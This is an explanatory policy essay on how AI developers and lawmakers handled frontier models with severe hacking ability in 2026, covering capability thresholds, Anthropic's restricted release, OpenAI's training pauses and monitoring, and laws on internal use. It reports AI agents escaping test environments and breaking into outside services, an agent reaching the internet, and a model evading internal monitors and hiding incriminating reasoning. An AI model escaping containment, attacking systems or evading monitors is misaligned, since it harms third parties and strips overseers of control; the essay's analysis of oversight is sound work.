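Intent is the hardest of the three to observe. A hospital's security team and a criminal planning to attack the hospital may both ask a model to find flaws in the same log-in program. The wording of the request may not reveal which of them sent it, so a developer has to rely partly on who the user is and what access they have.

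### The case for two thresholds

A defender of the categories can accept all this and still argue that the same capability may need one threshold for misuse and another for misalignment, because helping an expert takes less ability than acting alone. An expert chooses the target, notices when the model is wrong and tries another approach, while a model acting alone has to do all of that itself, perhaps for hours.

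A model can be much more likely to complete an attack with an expert's help than alone. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must work, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack alone is 0.9^32, or about 3%. If an expert corrects nine out of ten failed steps, each step works 99% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.99^32, or about 72%. This model would be a serious misuse risk even though it would be poor at carrying out attacks alone. A company with a single threshold for both risks would either act too late to stop the expert or impose restrictions against autonomous attacks before they were a danger.

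Some evidence from 2026 supports the defence. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams produced up to 4.1 times as much with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The figures may partly reflect which teams chose to use agents. In RAND's trial with 157 people, however, Aguirre and colleagues found that chatbots from 2025 raised the share of novices who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technically trained participants. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. A model could therefore help people start an attack even if it could not supply all the skill they lacked.

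Tests of models working alone also show that a model can have strong narrow skills but weaker autonomy. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of 70 separate hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. A company that looked only at the separate tasks would have overestimated what V4-Pro could do by itself.

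RAND then gave the challenges from its human trial to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that agents running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stalled. The agents used newer models than the people in the trial had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human. But the result undermines the idea that the threshold for AI acting alone is far off.

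The time between the thresholds is also shrinking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded that trend. If acting alone required completing tasks eight times as long as helping an expert did, a company would have had two years between the thresholds at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate.

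A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI cautions that the simulated networks were small and undefended. In September, the strongest models still had limits against real systems. Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the hardest challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. So a threshold for attacks on well-defended targets still separates some abilities from others.

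Even where two thresholds make sense, they don't separate misuse from misalignment. The lower one, for helping experts, concerns misuse. The higher one, for acting alone, concerns both, because a model that can attack autonomously is useful to a criminal with no skills and also dangerous when nobody is directing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) illustrates how closely misuse and misalignment are linked in practice. It treats help to human attackers and autonomous attack as separate risks, but estimates the help by having agents attempt hacking challenges without a human partner.

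The order of the thresholds can also reverse. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. A criminal outside a hospital still has to gain one, but a model that writes code for its developer already has one. The model may need much less skill to get past one internal restriction than to break into a hospital from the internet. If a company waits to add misalignment safeguards until a model can defeat well-defended targets alone, the safeguards may come too late for a model that already holds passwords to the training systems.

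## What did developers do when models reached severe hacking ability?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by restricting deployment, keeping its model from the public while its own staff had access to it. OpenAI also slowed development. It stopped some of its training, then released its model less than a month after first warning about it.

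### Anthropic's restricted release

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, offered it only to selected organisations for securing their own software. Claw Times, a technology news site, attributed the restriction to the model's ability to find flaws by itself.

Restricting access to the model is the response to misuse that the rule of thumb recommends, and it also helps defenders. A bank with access can find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally good tool. How much time the bank gains depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of everything else.

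Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find them. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic was withholding something valuable to attackers, but how much its partners gained is less certain. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the same level around November, so the restriction could delay attackers by about seven months.

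Anthropic ended the wait sooner than that, on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

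The restriction applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model for weeks before the announcement. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its position was therefore that safeguards could replace a halt on internal use, but gaps in its internal monitoring weakened that position.

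### OpenAI's summer of pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the model whose hacking ability OpenAI later judged Critical, was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts staff to suspicious activity by agents under test | The test continues |
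| 8 to 20 July | The main attack begins on 8 July and peaks from 11 to 13 July; OpenAI discovers it on 20 July | OpenAI moves to shut the agents down |
| Late July | OpenAI begins to rebuild the security of its research systems | Some reinforcement learning stops for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Astra work that falls short of stricter controls stops; the rest continues |
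| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause | The largest planned run is on hold; smaller-scale training and tests continue |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place for the large run | The large run restarts; some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI judges Astra Critical | Preparations for release continue |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Only selected testers get its most advanced hacking functions |
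| 20 September | An agent in a training run reaches the internet | That run stops, followed by other work on the most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI ends the second pause | Work resumes |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert and decided that the test did not need to stop. Going by the attack dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that was 11 days before the main attack began and 23 days before OpenAI discovered it.

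OpenAI has since changed what happens after such an alert. If its monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This is a much smaller halt provision than those in safety frameworks, since it stops one piece of work until a particular doubt is resolved.

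The model that broke into Hugging Face also lacked protections that OpenAI already had. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products were also off, as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach, which would mean the model was more dangerous during OpenAI's own testing than it would have been as a public product.

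### What set off the two-week pause

The dates suggest that OpenAI did not follow the order in its framework, which is to find a Critical capability and then halt. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week pause began, according to Shepparton News, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts the pause in late July. If it began by 31 July, it would have ended by 14 August, so at least half of it came before the announcement about Astra on 7 August.

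OpenAI's explanations differ on the role of the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August, it gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the breach to harden its training infrastructure. The 1 September account fits the dates better.

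OpenAI responded to the finding about Astra by requiring stricter isolation, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

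OpenAI stopped training several models because of the breach, in which models had acted without authorisation. In response to the capability finding, it sorted the work on one model by whether each activity was secure enough. Only the decision to stop training, which followed an incident rather than a test score, resembles what the rule of thumb prescribes for misalignment.

### Guarding against users and the model at once

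OpenAI's statement of 1 September covers both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions as a danger in both development and release, so misalignment is a reason to put conditions on release as well as on development.

The statement is less explicit about misuse inside the company. The malicious users it describes are people who might use Astra to attack well-defended systems, and most of the listed safeguards protect the public service. But OpenAI had already strengthened protection of the weights in August, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Encryption does little to stop a misaligned model already running with legitimate access, but it makes a stolen copy harder to use. So OpenAI was also guarding against theft during development, although its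 summary of the two dangers emphasises only the model's own conduct at that stage.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added classifiers to detect abuse. It gives accounts that seem risky a model that refuses a wider range of hacking requests. To guard against harmful actions the model might take on its own, OpenAI relied first on alignment training and then on monitors that read Astra's reasoning, check its actions and can stop a task. Staff cannot use a model with severe hacking ability internally until it passes an alignment evaluation. After release, OpenAI runs similar monitoring on every task in which Astra uses tools.

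The misalignment safeguards can interrupt customers' work. When a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI warned that this could happen to harmless work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that these capabilities could help defenders repair serious weaknesses but, without the right safeguards, could make attackers more effective. By September, both companies offered the public a model with safeguards and gave selected defenders access to more of its hacking ability. They differed mainly over whether to interrupt work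 inside the company.

### The test results behind the release

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was dangerous came from tests in which the model attacked well-defended software. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra discovered two flaws nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

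The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release was a comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account checks might catch someone who keeps trying. The 91.5% covers only the model's refusals on one set of attacks, so it doesn't tell us how likely OpenAI's whole defence is to hold.

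The second comparison concerns the model's own conduct. OpenAI simulated the hardest tasks from the hacking exercise involved in the Hugging Face breach and told the models to develop exploits. It also planted off-limits security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Sol tried to get at this infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The safeguards could monitor the models but not stop them, so the figures show what the models attempted when unblocked, not how often customers would see such behaviour.

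The strength of a zero result depends on the number of tests. If a model made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. The trap also copies a failure OpenAI already knew about, and a model might avoid it and still misbehave elsewhere, as Astra did in AISI's simulations.

OpenAI ran a broader comparison on more than 54,000 simulated tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. When researchers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without getting caught, it could sometimes evade the company's internal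 monitors.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model without updating its weights. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to all of a company's computing. If monitored inference made up a hypothetical 40% of that computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. The amount of compute needed for monitoring also varies a good deal between kinds of work.

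This money pays for a series of checks. The first runs on every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. It inspects the model's internal activity rather than its writing, so it may still work when the written reasoning is misleading. More expensive automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. Astra evaded the monitors in tests, however, which shows that the combination has gaps.

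### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches Critical triggers a halt until the company has specified a Critical standard of protection. OpenAI also requires safeguards for such a model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Between 7 August and 1 September, the company continued smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls.

The argument that OpenAI complied starts with the word "reaches", which can be read to mean that the duty to halt begins only when OpenAI finds a Critical capability. Throughout August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule one out. It found one on 1 September, when it also judged the safeguards sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending the halt when the duty to halt began.

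A defender can also argue that the clause exists to prevent development without adequate protection. On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls along with the finding and stopped the Astra work that did not meet them. Stopping the rest would have added little safety if that work was already well protected. It would also have left OpenAI with no way to find out whether it could safely restart the large run, because it was using smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards.

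However, "halt further development" most naturally means stopping all training, including smaller-scale training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold to give it time to work out further safeguards. OpenAI instead continued part of the work while it developed them. On 18 August it said that it had defined stronger security requirements and had *started* to implement them.

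If the duty to halt begins only with a formal finding, as the argument from the word "reaches" implies, a company can keep working until its safeguards are ready, make the finding then, and never have to halt. Williams and Freund had noticed a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical 25 days after saying that it might be. It restarted its largest run four days before that decision and released Astra two days after it. The clause gave OpenAI no reason to decide sooner, but nothing public shows that it delayed the finding to avoid a halt, and several weeks of further testing is a plausible explanation.

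OpenAI probably kept to the purpose of its promise better than to the wording. It accepted delays to its most important training before it was certain about Astra. But it fully served the purpose only if all the Astra work that continued had adequate protection. Outsiders could not check this, and OpenAI had not published a Critical standard to check the work against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework just as its models began to reach the levels described in it. Under the existing version, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

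Outside commentators mostly discussed whether the pause was useful, and less whether it satisfied the text. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign. In her view, companies should slow down to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not to wait for a fixed period. By that measure a short or partial halt can be enough, but someone has to judge whether the company met the standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

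### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. This did far less damage than the breach in July, but OpenAI's response was broader. It first stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

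OpenAI's explanation refers to its safety case for the training run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since OpenAI says its monitors detected the agent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). The company stopped work because one of its reasons for thinking the work was safe had turned out to be wrong, even though no model had crossed a new capability threshold.

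The condition for starting again was also clearer than the Critical clause. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers try to break the protections. It is much easier for an outsider to ask whether OpenAI had done those two things than whether a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

Kahn concludes that the steps OpenAI took after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient, because agents had again got out of a supposedly closed environment. That is hard to dispute with regard to the network controls, since the escape came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run on the basis of new security requirements. But the monitoring had improved since July, and the company stopped the run before anything comparable to the earlier breach happened. Transluce, an independent research organisation, also found evidence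 that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about it. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from its testing environments.

While that pause was in force, OpenAI also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI withheld release because of what the model itself might do, whereas the rule of thumb treats withholding release as the response to misuse.

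OpenAI has also paused internal use of a model over the same sort of problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff tried out a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Within a few months, concern about models' own conduct led OpenAI to stop training, stop internal use and withhold release in different cases.

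### Pausing while a rival carries on

Anthropic had cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause, but OpenAI paused alone. At the time, Anthropic was openly saying that it did not need to pause, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI wrote that it had spent a great deal of money and delayed its research. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the breach alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

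These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral halt impossible. They are much weaker evidence that a company would make a costly one. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered only some training, while work on products for customers continued. OpenAI kept its largest run paused for longer, but restarted it three weeks after the announcement about Astra and released Astra 27 days after that announcement. The second pause was broader but lasted only 11 days. Axios observed in August that both companies were taking precautions and that neither was stopping.

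Competition for researchers may even have pushed OpenAI towards a pause, because researchers who think a company is reckless can leave for a rival. Freedman argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics. Lawmakers also put pressure on OpenAI after the breach. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the restraint came from the framework. OpenAI might have paused without any written promise, and it might not have paused over Astra's test scores if the Hugging Face incident had never happened.

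Both companies say they would prefer to slow down together. Anthropic called in June for a global pause in AI development but did not stop its own work. Pachocki wanted to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown by late September. President Trump agreed that week to share information about AI dangers with China, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

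Without an agreement, a pause is hardest to sustain when it is long and the company's rivals are catching up or have overtaken it. OpenAI hasn't faced that situation, because each time it paused, it found safeguards it considered adequate within weeks. It expects to have to "hit pause" again. If it does so before an incident forces it to, or stays paused for months after a rival releases a stronger model, that will be far better evidence that a company can keep to a halt provision despite competition.

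## Do laws cover models that are used only inside the developer?

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. A government's power to make such decisions depends partly on when a company's legal duties begin. Product laws usually apply once a company places a product on the market, as do several AI laws. A company that uses a model for its own research may never place it on the market.

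The main laws are California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. The EU also has a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. All of them cover internal use to some extent, but none gives officials a clear power to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

| Rules | What triggers the duties | Does internal use count? | Insiders and theft | Can anyone order a halt? |
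|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Yes, in the company's framework and in confidential summaries | The company must describe how it protects unreleased weights from both | No; the state can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market, or putting an AI system into service | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | Cybersecurity duties for the most capable models | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market; its power over internal use is less clear |
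| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signing the Code, for models that the Act covers | Yes, but the detailed reports are due on release | Covers both, and sabotage by models | Signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but define "acceptable" themselves |
| RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, in nearly the same words as SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No; the state can seek penalties |

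### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Use by the company's own staff is therefore not deployment, and the company must publish a report on a new model's risks only when it deploys the model.

The definition of catastrophic risk is wider and includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

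This definition covers both misuse and misalignment, but it treats misuse by insiders unevenly. The weapons clause covers an employee who gets a model's help with a pathogen, but the cyberattack clause may not cover an employee who directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, because a human is overseeing the model. The attack would still break ordinary criminal law, but SB 53 might not require the company to plan for it.

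Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Another clause covers protecting unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which would include theft and an employee's secret retraining of a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

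Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a company's plan. But SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks. If a framework requires a halt and the company carries on, the Attorney General can sue, so a voluntary halt provision becomes enforceable in California. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. A company can also rewrite the provision if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may encourage companies to write vague halt provisions, since a precise one is easier to break.

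The incident-reporting rules are narrower. Theft of weights or loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign agency stole a company's weights, the company could have no duty to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception can count as an incident without any injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

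Late changes to the bill introduced some of these limits. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the changes restricted certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Contractors may have the same access as employees, so some of the people best placed to notice misuse lost those protections.

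### Europe: when internal use becomes "service"

The EU AI Act treats an AI model and an AI system built with it differently. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as covering internal deployment. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects a model to its code and computing power for everyday work has probably done both.

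The same recital contains an exception for models used purely in internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Overall, the recital therefore favours covering frontier models, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves.

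The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption protects projects such as building a misaligned model to study it, but that it should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up the development of its commercial models.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice contains more provisions on work inside a company. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code requires protection against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. The Code therefore treats a hostile employee and a misaligned model as parts of one security problem. It also requires signatories to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or test other models.

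That information belongs in a detailed Model Report, which is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, so they would know little about the model itself.

The Code is broader than the Act on halting. Its signatories agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers every stage at which a halt might help, but the company sets the criteria and judges whether they are met. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also request measures to reduce a serious systemic risk. These might include limits on internal use,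 but a company could argue that the measures do not apply to a model it has never placed on the market.

### New York: a register of developers

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It closely follows SB 53, including its provisions on internal use. The bill that legislators first passed went further and would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not to train one.

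The final Act differs from SB 53 in ways that could help regulators. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can make rules and might use them to clarify the duties on internal use. Registration identifies the company but does not reveal which models it runs internally or what they can do.

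New York's penalties are similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap as $1 million per violation. New York did not copy California's whistleblower protections, which Kwon and Casper regard as one of the few ways a regulator might learn about an internal model.

### Why coverage on paper may not be enough

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws, the first of which is unclear scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively", so a company has to decide whether the word refers to the number of staff using a model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A model may go from an experiment to a tool that everyone depends on without anybody deciding to deploy it.

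Internal systems also change faster than they are scheduled to be checked. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change seemed large enough to report. Europe's Code does require a new assessment after certain changes, such as access to additional tools, but the provider judges whether a change is material.

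The last gap is that regulators lack information, because an internal model produces none of the outside signals that a released one does. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to establish that the law covers a company, but can demand that information only after they have established that it does.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. This power could be weak for models used only inside the developer, because officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a system left the developer's custody. A company could break its duty to cooperate for years without consequences unless it released the model or an employee reported it.

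### What companies could report

Two proposals from April 2026 try to specify what a useful report would contain. Delaney and colleagues want one format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A company would have to write a new report whenever it began internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in it that the use was safe. A report on a dangerous model would therefore not have to wait for the next quarterly summary.

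For misbehaviour by a model, the report would include the model's abilities, its permissions, and the results of tests that tempt it to break rules. For misuse by insiders, the report would cover the extra help they get from the model, staff vetting, access controls, and logging. A regulator would see misuse and misalignment together, and could check whether the developer was relying on one safeguard, such as logging, to deal with both.

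Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Their definition includes models that the public can also use. Otherwise, a company could leave a released model out of its reports even while that model was helping to train its successor. They ask how long models work without human direction, which uses the company prohibits, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They also ask what share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally goes to those doing privileged tasks.

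Such reports would give a regulator more information than today's summaries, but they would still come from the company. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for independent checks of a summary's accuracy. Both proposals improve the evidence for deciding whether to halt, but neither gives anyone the authority to make that decision.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what its AI agents had done during testing. The case tests whether older laws can apply to a model that was never released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during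 testing.

The breach of Hugging Face in July is the main example. The complaint also describes attacks on websites and on foreign government databases holding health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped and later withheld details of the incidents from investigators.

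The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. The complaint's title page cites these laws but not SB 53. However, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. That alleged failure resembles a breach of the duty under SB 53 to comply with a published framework.

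California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful conduct and remedy the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained from that conduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties could reach $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the complaint, or $88 million if it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. An order restricting OpenAI's testing could matter more than either sum.

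The complaint criticises OpenAI for leaving out or removing its public safeguards during experiments, but an order to keep them on in every test could hide the dangers the tests are meant to measure. An order to isolate the tests and monitor them properly would address the escapes without hiding those dangers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General on industry-wide standards. Anthropic's models have also reached real systems during tests, which supports the first part of his reply but doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own monitoring was inadequate. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators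 would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

The allegations are unproven. If California wins, a court could restrict internal testing without deciding whether OpenAI had "deployed" anything, because the alleged harm reached people outside the company. This approach would be harder to use against sabotage that stayed inside a company, or against a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone.

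### Would a power to block deployment reach internal use?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more direct government power. Under its Advanced AI Framework, the government could "block or deter dangerous deployments". Independent evaluators would first test the most powerful models. Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

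Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to limit the government's power to halt deployments to four areas: biological weapons, hacking, control over AI systems and automated AI research. He also wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, did not let the evaluator block anything.

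Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that it is unclear whether blocking deployment would also stop internal use. This matters most for loss of control and automated research, where a model can do much of the damage while only its developer is using it. If Congress defined deployment as SB 53 does, a company could fail the test, keep the model off the market and still use it to build the next one. If Congress used Meta's definition, which counts internal use as deployment, the government could stop that use too.

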